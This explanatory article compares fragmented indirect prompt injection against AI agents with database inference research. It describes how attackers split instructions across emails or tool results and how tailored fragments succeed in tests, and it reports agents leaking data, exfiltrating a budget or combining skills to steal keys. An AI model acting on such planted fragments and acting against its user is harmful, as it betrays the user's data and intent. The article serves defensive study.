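# Harmless inputs that combine into harmful instructions for AI agents, and what database inference research teaches about them

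## Multilevel databases, AI agents and the problem of harmless parts

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email client or a web browser, and reading what they return. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can try to plant an instruction there. An attacker can also use a fragmented instruction, whose pieces, called fragments, are spread over several emails, web pages or stored notes. No fragment looks harmful by itself, and the harm appears only once the agent has combined them.

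Computer security researchers faced a similar problem long before language models. From the 1970s to the 2000s, they studied databases whose users could work out secrets from facts they were allowed to see. They built methods for detecting this, learned where the methods failed, and proved some versions of the task impossible. Only some of their results apply to AI agents, because the two kinds of system work differently.

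### Labels and clearances

A multilevel secure database labels each piece of data with its level of secrecy. In US government practice, the labels run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, and a person's clearance is the highest level at which the government trusts that person after vetting. The central rule is that nobody can read data labelled above their own clearance. A companion rule, which David Bell and Len LaPadula built into their standard model of 1973, forbids programs from copying data to a place with a lower label, where less trusted people could read it. The system enforces both rules regardless of what its users want. Researchers often simplify to two levels and speak of high and low data, and high and low users.

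Suppose an air force keeps a table of ten flights, seven of them Unclassified and three Secret. A request for all flights returns ten rows to a user with a Secret clearance and seven to a user without one. The university lecture slides *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021) describe this as users with different clearances seeing different versions of the same table. The slides also list Oracle, Sybase and TruData as vendors with multilevel versions of their commercial products.

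The rule controls what people read, but they can still infer secrets from what they are allowed to see. If the flights have consecutive numbers, the low user sees seven numbers with three gaps and knows that three secret flights exist. Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel gave a subtler example in a 1991 workshop paper, which Burns (1993) collected in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*. A flight's destination may be secret while the aircraft's range, payload and departure field are low data. Someone who combines the three can rule out most airports, and can then rule out more by checking which of the rest can handle such an aircraft.

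Sometimes plain arithmetic is enough. Chen (2005), in *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases*, describes an attack on a statistical database, which answers questions about groups of people but refuses questions about individuals. Let *a*₁ to *a*₅ be five people's salaries. The attacker asks for the average of *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, then for the average of *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄ and *a*₅, and finally for the average of *a*₄ and *a*₅. If the answers are *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃, then

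*a*₁ = 3*m*₁ − 4*m*₂ + 2*m*₃.

If the answers are 55, 50 and 52.5 thousand, the first person earns 165 − 200 + 105 = 70 thousand. Each question was about a group, so checking each one separately would have given no grounds for refusing any of them.

No one breaks into anything in these examples. In *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s survey for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues stress that the leak comes from the nature of the information and its meaning in context, while every security mechanism works as intended. The US Defense Department's top grade for secure systems, A1, required verified protection of data. In another paper from the 1991 workshop, Sushil Jajodia concluded that a database could earn this grade and still leak secrets through deduction.

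### Inference and aggregation

The inference problem arises when users deduce protected information from data they are allowed to see. Ashby and colleagues contrast it with direct disclosure, in which the system gives high data to a low user. Inference takes some work by the user, and the result is often uncertain. Users can also infer a secret that isn't stored in the database. For example, they could still narrow down the destinations if these were deleted from the flight table.

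A user can draw on many kinds of information. Ashby and colleagues list the names of tables and columns, the rules that stored values must obey, the absence of data, and changes in data over time. A user can also draw on knowledge from outside the database: specialist knowledge of the field, common knowledge and common sense. Jajodia thought this outside knowledge was the biggest difficulty, because nobody can determine precisely what a user knows. Many researchers therefore adopted the closed-world assumption that inferences use only what is stored in the database, which made the problem manageable by leaving out a large part of it.

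The aggregation problem arises when a collection of items is more sensitive than any single item in it. Jajodia used "aggregation" only for large collections of similar items, whereas Ashby and colleagues used it for both data association and cardinal aggregation.

In data association, the sensitive information is a link between items of different kinds. In the standard example, a payroll, the list of employees' names and the list of salaries are both open, but which salary belongs to which name is secret. The designer can protect this link by putting names and salaries in separate tables with low labels and storing the link between them in a third table with a high label.

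Garvey, Lunt and Stickel showed how easily that arrangement can fail. Suppose the designer adds each employee's start date, which is not sensitive, to the table of salaries. Colleagues often know when someone joined, or can find out. They can then look up that date in the salary table and, if few people started that day, learn the person's salary or something close to it. It is easy to fix this by storing the date with the names instead, but harder to notice that a fix is needed. The database would not normally contain the fact that a start date can identify a person, so a program checking the design for leaks would have to get that fact from somewhere else.

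Cardinal aggregation concerns many items of the same kind. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to say what such a policy protects. It might be the size of the staff, the strength of particular departments, or the identity of a few special employees, and each would call for a different rule. They give a clearer example from network management. Knowing about one or two broken circuits helps a saboteur little, but a list of every broken circuit may show that the whole network temporarily depends on a single line. Staff could not repair the network if they had to keep each fault report secret.

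Victoria Ashby told the 1991 workshop that classification guides for some army systems treated five or fewer records as unclassified and more than five as secret. Some of her listeners replied that the real secret was what someone could infer from the records, so the records were the wrong thing to guard. A US federal regulation on classified information, *§ 1203.302*, seems closer to their view. It lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship that the individual items do not, so under that wording the number of items alone is not a reason for secrecy.

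Of the two kinds of aggregation, Ashby and colleagues considered data association controllable through careful design with labels. They reported no effective mechanism for controlling cardinal aggregation, and noted that some researchers thought cardinal aggregation policies fundamentally unsound.

The harmless pieces were nearly always kept at a low classification because people needed them to do their jobs. In Jajodia's example, the amount of fuel a plane takes on is a clue to its secret destination, but classifying that amount as Secret would mean clearing everybody who fuels planes to that level. He was content to let the clue through because many destinations need about the same amount of fuel. An agent's owner faces a similar trade-off, since an assistant that isn't allowed to read incoming email is safe from malicious email but of little use.

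### What an AI agent reads

*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes an agent as a system that plans, keeps a memory, uses tools and acts on its surroundings. An agent runs in a loop. Software around the model assembles the context, the text the model will read, from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, such as a search of the user's inbox. The software carries out the call and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before choosing its next step. A long task may repeat this loop hundreds of times. Many agents also save notes in one session and load them in another, so a line from an email that arrived in March may still influence what the agent does in June.

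All this text reaches the model as a single sequence. In *Explaining prompt injection*, Rijo (2026) attributes the weakness to the lack of anything in the sequence that reliably separates the developer's orders from material the model should treat as data. Developers insert markers between the parts and train models to treat the parts differently, but this is a learned tendency that clever text can overcome. A multilevel database, by contrast, checks a label and a clearance before it releases a row.

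Indirect prompt injection exploits this gap by planting text in content an agent reads, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the person attacking a language model was the person typing to it. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves outside material, a stranger can attack it by putting text on a web page that a search will find or in an email that an assistant will process. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools. They also warned that an application might copy planted text into its own memory, where it would affect later sessions.

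Attackers have since taken up the idea. Chhabra and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in mid-2025 that meant a suitably written email could cause the assistant to send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another security company, Barracuda, had found phishing emails aimed at both human readers and AI assistants. These reports show that attackers do plant text for AI agents, but they are not evidence that criminals have begun to split it into fragments.

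*Divide and Inject* (2026) tests whether an attacker can split an instruction into incomplete pieces, place them in material that an AI agent's tools retrieve, and have the agent reconstruct the aim. The attacks succeeded often enough that the paper recommends including such cases in safety evaluations.

In an invented example, a user asks an office agent to send out the papers for Thursday's meeting. One document in the shared folder gives a routine description of which files count as meeting papers, and the description covers a confidential budget. An email mentions that an outside archive keeps a copy of all meeting papers. A contact list gives the archive's address, which belongs to the attacker. None of the three contains an instruction, and an honest colleague could have written any of them. An agent that trusts all three will email the budget to the attacker as part of the task.

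This case is closer to the payroll than to the telephone book, because the danger lies in how three particular pieces fit together. A limit on how many outside documents an agent may read, like the army's limit of five records, would miss that combination unless it were set so low that it stopped ordinary work. This case also differs from both database examples in that the victim's own assistant combines the pieces and acts on the result, whereas in a database the adversary combines the facts to learn something.

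### Four cases that are easily confused

People use phrases such as "harmless parts, harmful whole" for at least four situations, which differ in who supplies the parts and who combines them.

| Case | Who supplies the parts | Who combines them | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fragments | A third party, through content that the agent reads | The agent, while serving an honest user | The agent acts against its user |
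| Split request | The user, over many questions | The user | The user gets help that the model would have refused if asked outright |
| Bad combination of tools | Whoever installs the tools or skills, usually in good faith | The agent | Ordinary steps add up to an effect that nobody wanted |
| Accumulated reads | The data's owner, who permits each read | The agent or its user | Protected information comes out |

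Split requests predate AI agents. Greshake and colleagues mention payload splitting among the tricks that earlier researchers borrowed from classical computer security to get past language models' filters. In those attacks the user split the request, and such a user resembles Chen's attacker with the three averages. The company running the model can at least review everything one account has asked, although a patient user may open several accounts.

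A bad combination of tools can cause harm without an attacker. If one tool reads private files and another posts to a public website, each is sensible on its own, but an agent with both can publish a private file by mistake. Chhabra and colleagues describe a related hazard, in which a vague request or gradual drift in a long conversation leads an agent into harmful actions that nobody intended. Real incidents can involve both a bad combination of tools and planted text. EchoLeak depended on an assistant that processed mail from strangers, had access to sensitive data and could send data out.

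An agent's accumulated reads pose the same inference problem as a database user's. Chen remarked in 2005 that data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections, "automates the inference problem", and the remark applies at least as well to an agent that can read thousands of documents in an afternoon. An agent with access to the salary table, which includes start dates, and a staff newsletter welcoming new colleagues might match a name to a salary in a routine summary, even if nobody asked it to.

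What follows is mainly about planted fragments, with the other three cases as comparisons. In split requests, and often in accumulated reads, the potential attacker is the person asking the questions, as database researchers expected. With planted fragments, the person asking is honest, and a record of their requests would contain nothing unusual. The attacker may have written the last fragment weeks before the agent read it.

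## Do agents act on instructions scattered across sources?

Planted fragments work only if an agent reads them all, works out how they fit together, and acts on the result without noticing that something is wrong. In 2026, researchers tested these steps in chat models, which only write text, and in agents with tools. Fragmented instructions worked, in some tests more often than complete ones. But the results differ so widely between models that an average is a poor guide to any particular agent.

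### Harm that a model has to infer

Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gave 15 chat models 100 harmful requests from a standard test collection. They presented each request whole and also split into two, three and four fragments, from which the model had to infer the request. Every input ended with the same neutral question. The researchers also varied the input's length, from the request or fragments alone up to 64,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

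The models responded safely in 95 to 100% of cases on average when the request appeared in full, depending on the length of the input, but in only 40 to 60% when they had to infer it. Across the three fragmented forms, the safe share fell from 55% with the shortest inputs to 42% with the longest. These figures may overstate the models' safety. An automated judge scored each response from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning that it fulfilled the harmful request, so partial help counted as safe.

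On the longest fragmented inputs, GPT-5.2 responded safely in 75 to 82% of cases, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 2 to 14%.

Combining the fragments seems to be easier for a model than recognising that the result is harmful. Fu and colleagues split up harmless requests in the same way and gave them to GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which interpreted them correctly in 95 to 100% of cases. But when a harmful request was split into four fragments and placed in the longest input, the same model responded safely only 40% of the time. With medium-length inputs, its written reasoning showed that it combined the fragments without recognising the harm in 72.7% of cases on the lowest reasoning-effort setting and 13.0% on the highest.

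More reasoning made a larger model safer too. With the longest inputs, GPT-oss-120b's share of safe responses rose from 12% at low reasoning effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high, so even at high effort it fulfilled more than a third of the harmful requests. Extra safety training, using the better of two methods, raised a small model's share of safe responses to fragmented requests from 34% to 82%, but the retrained model refused 41% of the harmless prompts in a separate test, up from under 2%.

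These results apply only partly to agents. The test requests were for things a model should refuse whoever asks, such as help with a crime. An attacker who plants fragments may only want an agent to forward a report or delete a file, which are ordinary office actions that are wrong only because the user didn't ask for them. A model could become very good at detecting dangerous subjects and still miss this kind of attack. But an agent, unlike Fu and colleagues' models, has a separate request from an honest user and can check its planned actions against it.

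### Agents that read fragments

*Divide and Inject* reports tests of seven models as agents that handled email, worked with code on GitHub, or read and wrote messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. Each model ran in all three environments. Each environment had three ordinary user tasks, and the researchers paired each task with nine attacker goals: three that leaked data, three that damaged someone's reputation and three that deleted something. Each model was therefore tested on 81 pairs of task and goal. The attacker could put text in emails, code repositories or messages that the agent might read, but could not change the user's request or the developer's instructions.

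The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Another language model judged this from the agent's tool calls and the state of the environment afterwards, so reading or mentioning the planted text was not enough to count as a success.

The main comparison covers three attacks. In the first, the attacker planted one complete malicious instruction and kept revising it in response to what the agent did. In the second, the attacker did the same with an instruction split into fragments. In the third, the attacker used fragments but didn't revise them. On average, the revised fragments succeeded in 61.4% of pairs, the revised complete instruction in 32.8%, and the unrevised fragments in 5.1%.

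The unrevised fragments followed Fu and colleagues' method, which often gets past chat models but rarely moved an agent until someone tailored the attack to that agent. The two higher figures assume a persistent attacker, who could make up to 129 trial runs against the target for each pair and needed only one success. The 61.4% is therefore the share of cases in which such an attacker eventually found something that worked. The chance that any one planted text succeeds could be much lower. The attacker also needs a copy of the agent to practise on, which is easy to get for a product on general sale but harder for an agent that a company has built for its own staff.

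| Model | Complete instruction, revised | Fragments, unrevised | Fragments, revised | Revised fragments in separate tool results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 2.5% | 58.0% | 59.3–70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 3.7% | 65.4% | 55.6–77.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 0.0% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 4.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 3.7% | 61.7% | 85.2–96.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 13.6% | 91.4% | 37.0–44.4% |
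| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 7.4% | 72.8% | 33.3–51.9% |
| Average | 32.8% | 5.1% | 61.4% | 40.7–47.6% |

Revised fragments beat the revised complete instruction on every model, but on GPT-4.1 by only one pair out of 81. The researchers also tried other published attacks that use complete instructions, and one of these beat the fragments on two models, with 66.7% on GPT-4.1 and 84.0% on Ministral-3-14B. Fragments had a large advantage in email (69.8% against 31.7%) and Slack (55.0% against 15.9%), and a small one on GitHub (59.3% against 50.8%). The researchers repeated the whole search for a working attack three times on four of the models, and the fragments won on all four with little variation between runs, so luck in the search doesn't explain the main result.

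However, splitting an instruction helped only in the longer of two text lengths tested. The researchers compared fragments with a complete instruction in retrieved texts on four models. In the longer texts, fragments succeeded in 75.3% of pairs and the complete instruction in 25.3%. In the shorter texts, fragments never succeeded, while the complete instruction succeeded in 29.3%.

In the main test, both fragments reached the agent inside a single piece of retrieved content. A further test delivered them in separate tool results, which is closer to an instruction scattered across sources. The attack's average success rate was 40.7% in one version of this test and 47.6% in another with more text. Against Qwen-3.6-27B, the success rate fell from 71.6% of pairs in the main test to 3.7%, whereas Ministral-3-14B became more vulnerable. The researchers also changed other parts of the attack for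 this test, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from separating the fragments. Still, several of these agents assembled and carried out an instruction that no single tool result contained in full.

To test whether the agents needed both fragments, the researchers took attacks that had succeeded against four of the models and removed parts of them. Besides its two fragments, each attack contained a general prompt to combine them, with no details of the goal. No attack succeeded with only that prompt, but between 0% and 29.3% succeeded with the prompt and one fragment, depending on the model and the environment. Most of the attacks therefore needed both fragments, but in some cases one fragment gave the agent enough information to guess the rest.

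That result raises doubt about how harmless the parts were. The researchers required only that neither fragment state the complete instruction, so a fragment could still look suspicious. The general prompt is itself an instruction, placed in content that should contain none. *Divide and Inject* therefore gives good evidence that agents will complete an incomplete instruction, but weaker evidence that they would be misled by plain statements like those in the invented meeting-papers case.

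A user might not notice either kind of attack. Under the revised fragments, agents completed the user's own task in 49.4% of cases on average, and the attacker's goal succeeded in 61.4%. These figures total more than 100%, so in at least a tenth of cases the agent must have done both what the user asked and what the attacker wanted.

### Newer models and the software around them

GPT-5.6-Luna was by far the most resistant of the seven models. Revised fragments succeeded against it in 7 of 81 pairs, all in email, and never when they arrived in separate tool results. The revised complete instruction succeeded once.

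Training may explain much of this. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI had another model generate attacks and used them to strengthen the GPT-5.6 family. When OpenAI then tested models in that family against indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded in 2.94% of attempts against Luna, 3.32% against Terra and 3.77% against Sol. These rates count single attempts, so they are not comparable with those in *Divide and Inject*. But if the training made Luna resistant, it seems to help against fragments as well as complete instructions. It may help less against fragments, though seven successes with fragments and one with complete instructions are weak evidence of a difference.

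Developers have since reported further gains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, which means the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480. The security company Gray Swan separately tested models with 1,810 attacks collected from its public contests. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic likewise describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

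It is unclear how far these gains extend to fragmented instructions. OpenAI's account of its prompt-injection tests for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention any in which the instruction was split. *Divide and Inject* doesn't cover any models from the GPT-6 generation, and it leaves a wider set of frontier models and stronger defences to future work. Its 61.4% figure comes from seven models facing a patient attacker, so it would be a bad estimate of the risk to a well-defended agent running on a model from late 2026.

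The software around a model can also affect whether it complies. In August 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported on controlled tests of an attack called GhostSplice, in which the same model refused in one coding client and complied in another.

### Harmless skills and permitted queries

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often bad combinations of skills do harm. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people download to give an agent new abilities, and security scanners check them one at a time. The researchers picked 560 pairs from 4,000 skills in two public marketplaces, with 70 pairs for each of eight harmful outcomes, such as stealing passwords or installing a hidden way into a computer. Each skill in a pair supplied part of what the outcome needed. In one pair, the first skill loads a program's settings, including its access keys, and the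 second sends whatever data it receives to an outside address.

Three scanners each passed about 98% of these skills. When an agent used the unmodified skills together, the harmful outcome occurred for 27.9% of pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini. The requests in this test included hints that helped the agent connect the two skills, so these rates apply when someone is trying to cause harm.

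Another test was closer to an accident because the request described only an ordinary task. The selected pairs produced the harmful outcome in 17.0% of cases, compared with 3.1% for pairs drawn at random. Even 3.1% could be too low as an estimate of accidents, since the researchers checked each pair for one outcome and did not count any other damage. Someone who can edit the skills can cause harm far more often. After the researchers revised both skills in a pair, 52.3% of the selected pairs caused the harmful outcome in response to an ordinary request. The scanners, which checked one skill at a time, still passed between 92 and 97% of the revised skills.

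The evidence on accumulated reads comes from data agents, which answer questions in plain language by writing database queries, running them and summarising the results. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user could get protected information out of such agents through permitted queries. In their example, the user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total excluding North. If North has only one taxpayer, subtracting the second answer from the first gives the tax that person paid. Chen's attack with three salary averages uses the same kind of arithmetic.

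The researchers tried two versions of the attack, with 25 test cases each. In one, the user asks the questions one by one. In the other, the user states a broad aim, and the agent plans the queries and combines the answers itself.

| System | User asks step by step | Agent plans the queries |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-source data agents | 8–44% | 20–40% |
| Databricks Genie | 0% | 4% |
| Google BigQuery's agent | 12% | 12% |

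The two commercial services did better than most of the open-source systems, but with 25 cases, 4% is one success and 12% is three. Success rates also depended on the language model. DB-GPT, one of the open-source systems, had success rates of 44% and 40% with its original model. With three other models, the rates ranged from 16 to 32% for step-by-step questions and from 4 to 8% when the agent planned the queries.

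These figures probably overstate how often inference alone succeeds. Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even if the user did not recover a complete record. They also link both attacks to a second weakness. Many data agents reach the database through one shared account that can read more than the individual user is allowed to see. Some of the successes may therefore be partly due to excessive access, which a database administrator can fix without solving the inference problem.

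When the agent plans the queries, the attack has no close counterpart among older attacks on databases. Chen's attacker had to know which averages to ask for and how to combine them, but here the user only has to name a goal and the agent works out both. Each query still passes its own check because the systems don't track what earlier answers have revealed. Wang and colleagues recommend controls that track the information released over a whole session.

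## How inference channels were defined and searched for in database designs

Tracking what a session has released works only while a user is asking questions. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, many database researchers instead searched the design of the tables for dangerous combinations before anyone had asked a question, and tried to remove them by changing labels. They first had to define what counted as a dangerous combination.

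An inference channel is a route by which someone can derive protected information from permitted information. Dorothy Denning gave one of the simplest tests for a leak, which Ashby and colleagues describe in their survey. There is an inference problem if the data a user may not see overlaps with what the user knows, whether from earlier answers or from elsewhere. The test gives no method for finding out what a user knows or can work out, and later definitions tried to supply one.

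### Deductive, abductive and probabilistic channels

Garvey, Lunt and Stickel, in the 1991 paper that Burns collected, sorted channels by how far the low data lead towards the secret. A deductive channel exists when the secret can be strictly proved from the low data. An abductive channel exists when the proof has gaps that a user could fill with plausible assumptions. Abduction is reasoning that looks for assumptions from which a given conclusion would follow. A probabilistic channel exists when a user can reach the secret with a degree of belief above an acceptable limit.

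The same researchers, now with Xiaolei Qian, gave an example in IFIP WG 11.3 (1992), the proceedings of a conference on database security. An air force keeps three tables with a low classification. One lists each flight's number, departure time and destination, the second lists each flight number's mission, and the third lists its cargo. The air force wants to hide the mission of the flight leaving for a given place at a given time. It can't, because the tables create a deductive channel, which lets anyone look up the flight number and then use it to look up the mission.

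The designer closes this channel by raising the mission table to Secret. But users can still look up the cargo, and someone who knows which cargoes go with which missions can work out the mission. The database doesn't store that link, so the remaining channel is abductive. If the link is only usually true, as when a flight carrying weapons is probably on a war mission, the channel is probabilistic.

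Garvey, Lunt and colleagues expected deductive channels to be fairly rare and easy to find. They thought abductive and probabilistic channels were more common and harder to find.

They also had to decide which deductions matter, since many consequences of a secret are harmless. For example, if a company president's secret salary is $2 million, it follows that the president earns more than $50,000, which anyone would have guessed. They therefore counted a deduction as a leak only if its conclusion was something the database explicitly protects.

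The 1991 paper also proposed a way of ranking abductive channels. A program works backwards from the secret through known rules until it reaches low data or has to assume something. Each step and each assumption adds a penalty to the proof, and proofs with lower totals rank higher. Large penalties for assumptions favor long proofs that assume little, while small ones favor short proofs that assume more.

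For the payroll with start dates, such a program would report that a salary might leak if someone knows the employee's name and start date, and if few people started on that day. A security manager can then judge whether those assumptions are realistic. If every proof needs assumptions that are rated very unlikely, the manager may decide that the secret is safe enough. But the ratings would have to reflect what users are likely to know, and Jajodia thought nobody could determine that precisely.

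### Measuring a partial leak

Denning and Matthew Morgenstern had already proposed a numerical measure in 1986. It uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among eight equally likely airports has 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions settle it. In general, if the possible values of *y* have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy *H*(*y*) is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over these probabilities.

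Let *H*(*y* | *x*) be the uncertainty about *y* that remains once someone knows *x*. Denning and Morgenstern's measure is the share of the original uncertainty that *x* removes:

INFER(*x* → *y*) = (*H*(*y*) − *H*(*y* | *x*)) / *H*(*y*).

A score of 0 means that *x* gives no information about *y*, and a score of 1 means that *x* determines *y* completely. If knowing an aircraft's range always narrows eight equally likely destinations to two, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 1, and the score is (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67. Ashby and colleagues valued the measure because it treats inference as a matter of degree.

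The measure also allows an exact definition of harmless parts forming a harmful whole. Let *a* and *b* be the results of two independent fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1. Let the secret *s* be their exclusive-or, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Before seeing *a* or *b*, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about *s*.

If the observer learns that *a* is 0, then *s* equals *b*. If *a* is 1, then *s* is the opposite of *b*. Either way, *b* is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so 1 bit of uncertainty about *s* remains and INFER(*a* → *s*) = (1 − 1)/1 = 0. By the same argument, *b* alone scores 0. But someone who has both can calculate *s*, so INFER(*a*, *b* → *s*) = (1 − 0)/1 = 1.

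No checker that examines one item at a time can find anything in this example, because neither item reveals anything by itself. Checking pairs isn't a general solution either. Suppose the secret is whether an odd number of ten coins came up heads. Any nine of the coins score 0, and all ten score 1. To be sure, a checker would have to test every possible combination, and 30 items have more than a billion combinations.

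Few real secrets are like the exclusive-or, where each input reveals nothing by itself. An aircraft's range and its payload each rule out some airports, so each would score above 0, and a checker could start with the items that reveal most. The exclusive-or is the extreme case, but it shows that a dangerous combination doesn't have to contain a suspicious part.

Denning and Morgenstern admitted two faults in their measure. The first is that *H*(*y* | *x*) is difficult or impossible to determine. It is easy for coins, but for a flight's destination someone would have to estimate the probability of each airport given every combination of facts a user might have.

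The second fault is that the measure takes no account of the effort a deduction needs. With few exceptions, an attacker could recover an encrypted message by trying every possible key. In principle the encrypted text therefore leaves no uncertainty about the original, and it gets a score of 1, the same as if the message had not been encrypted. In practice nobody could try all the keys. (The online text of the survey misprints the remaining uncertainty in this example as 1, when it should be 0.)

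Thuraisingham (1987), in *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines*, objected that definitions based on uncertainty lacked a suitable formal account of uncertainty. She instead used logic to check whether any statement above a given level follows from everything the system has released at that level, combined with the rules about the world that users are likely to know.

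She proposed storing those rules in a separate knowledge base, because ordinary database tables could not express them. For example, the rule that a father's father is a grandfather lets a program derive family links that no table contains. The analysis can then use some outside knowledge, but only if somebody has written it down. However, testing whether a secret can be derived gives only a yes or a no, so it would miss a partial leak, such as one that narrows eight possible airports to two.

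### The closed-world assumption and Marks's guarantee

Morgenstern used the INFER measure to define the "sphere of influence" of a core of low data, meaning everything that someone could infer from it. A fact counts as inferred once the uncertainty about it has fallen by a set threshold. If the sphere contains high data, there is an inference channel, and a program can trace it by working back from the high data to the low data that help reveal them. A low threshold produces many alarms, whereas a high one misses partial leaks. Garvey, Lunt and colleagues found this approach appealing in theory but impractical for realistic problems.

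The closed-world assumption narrowed the search because a program had to consider only inferences whose starting facts and conclusions were both in the database. The assumption covers seven of the eleven types of information that Ashby and colleagues list as usable for inferences.

In the flight example, a closed-world search would miss the remaining leak, and the design would appear safe, because no stored fact connects cargo with mission once the mission table is Secret. Garvey, Lunt and colleagues thought such searches were not enough to address the problem meaningfully.

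The assumption also makes it risky to delete a secret. Leonard Binns of the US Defense Department pointed out in the IFIP WG 11.3 proceedings that users can still infer classified data after all of it is removed from a system, because they infer it from permitted data. An inference tool can no longer detect this, however, because it has no record of what it should protect. Binns concluded that a tool works better the more information it has, including the secrets.

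Marks found a way to rule out some inferences from outside knowledge by looking only at the database. Suppose a user with low clearance can see that a flight carries medical supplies, but not that it is on a relief mission. If a chain of sound general rules led from "medical supplies" to "relief mission", every flight with medical supplies would be on a relief mission. A single flight that carries medical supplies on some other mission therefore proves that no such chain exists, even if the designer doesn't know what the rules might have been.

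Marks stated this in terms of material implication. A low pattern materially implies a high pattern when every record that fits the low one also fits the high one. If any record in the database fits the low pattern but not the high one, no chain of reasoning leads from the low pattern to the high one, even with outside knowledge. If the implication holds, such a chain may exist, and the database can't be used to rule it out.

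The test raises false alarms. If the only two flights that leave on Tuesdays happen to be reconnaissance missions, then "Tuesday" implies "reconnaissance", although the day has nothing to do with the mission. The problem is worse for facts that single out one record. If only one flight goes to Oslo at nine o'clock, then "Oslo at nine" implies whatever that flight's mission is. Most tables have a column, such as the flight number, that uniquely identifies each record, so applying the test strictly would raise alarms almost everywhere.

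The guarantee also covers only conclusions that a user can be certain of, so good guesses remain possible. If 19 of 20 flights with medical supplies are relief missions, medical supplies do not strictly imply a relief mission, but a user who guesses "relief" will usually be right. The guarantee also seems to cover only general rules, so someone who has learned an extra fact about one flight, perhaps from a crew member, could still work out its mission.

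### Searching for second paths

In 1988, Thomas Hinke proposed a more practical search, which looked for pairs of items whose direct link is classified high but which are also connected by another path through tables classified low. Binns later defined the method formally and called it secondary path analysis.

Ashby and colleagues illustrate database design with an invented company whose employees work on projects that clients sponsor. The company wants to hide which client sponsors which project. Suppose it also records which clients its employees visit, to book their travel.

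| Table | What it links | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Project and client | High |
| Assignments | Employee and project | Low |
| Visits | Employee and client | Low |

The search treats each column as a point and each table as a set of lines between points. It begins with the protected pair, project and client, and lists every path between them that doesn't use the same table or column twice. The label of a path is the highest label of any table along it, because a user must be able to read every table to follow the path. The direct path uses the sponsorship table, so it is high. The other path runs from project to employee through the assignments table, and from employee to client through the visits table. Both tables are low, so the path is low. Because the two paths have different labels, the search reports a possible channel.

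The program needed only the connections between tables, not a rule that people tend to visit the clients they work for. Hinke considered this an important result because earlier methods needed a written rule for each kind of inference.

But a connection between tables doesn't always reveal the secret. If Ann works only on Project Heron and visits only the navy, the low path points to the navy as Heron's sponsor. If Ben works on two projects and visits two clients, the path gives four possible project-client pairs and no way to choose among them. A prototype built by the company TRW used Hinke's method to run queries from time to time and record any rows that completed a path. A security officer could then decide what to do.

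The low path may also lead to a slightly different fact from the confidential one. In one of Binns's examples, an employee's pay grade is confidential, but one low table gives each employee's job, another gives the minimum grade for each job, and a third gives the salary for each grade. A user who follows these tables learns the lowest salary the employee could have, which may not be the actual salary. A search that only compares the two ends of a path can't distinguish between the two.

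A large database contains many paths, so Binns suggested two ways to shorten the search. One is to estimate the probability that each step identifies the right item, multiply the probabilities along the path, and ignore paths whose product falls below a threshold. For example, if the steps have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, so a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the path. Binns left open how to obtain the probabilities.

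The other way is to ignore long paths, on the grounds that people are less likely to notice them. That reasoning made sense for someone typing queries by hand, but it is less reasonable for an agent that can plan and run hundreds of queries.

Second-path analysis can only find inferences that move from one item to the next through tables. It would miss the exclusive-or, where neither coin alone supports an inference, and Chen's attack with three averages, which needs arithmetic. It would also miss the link from cargo to mission unless somebody added it to the diagram.

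### DISSECT

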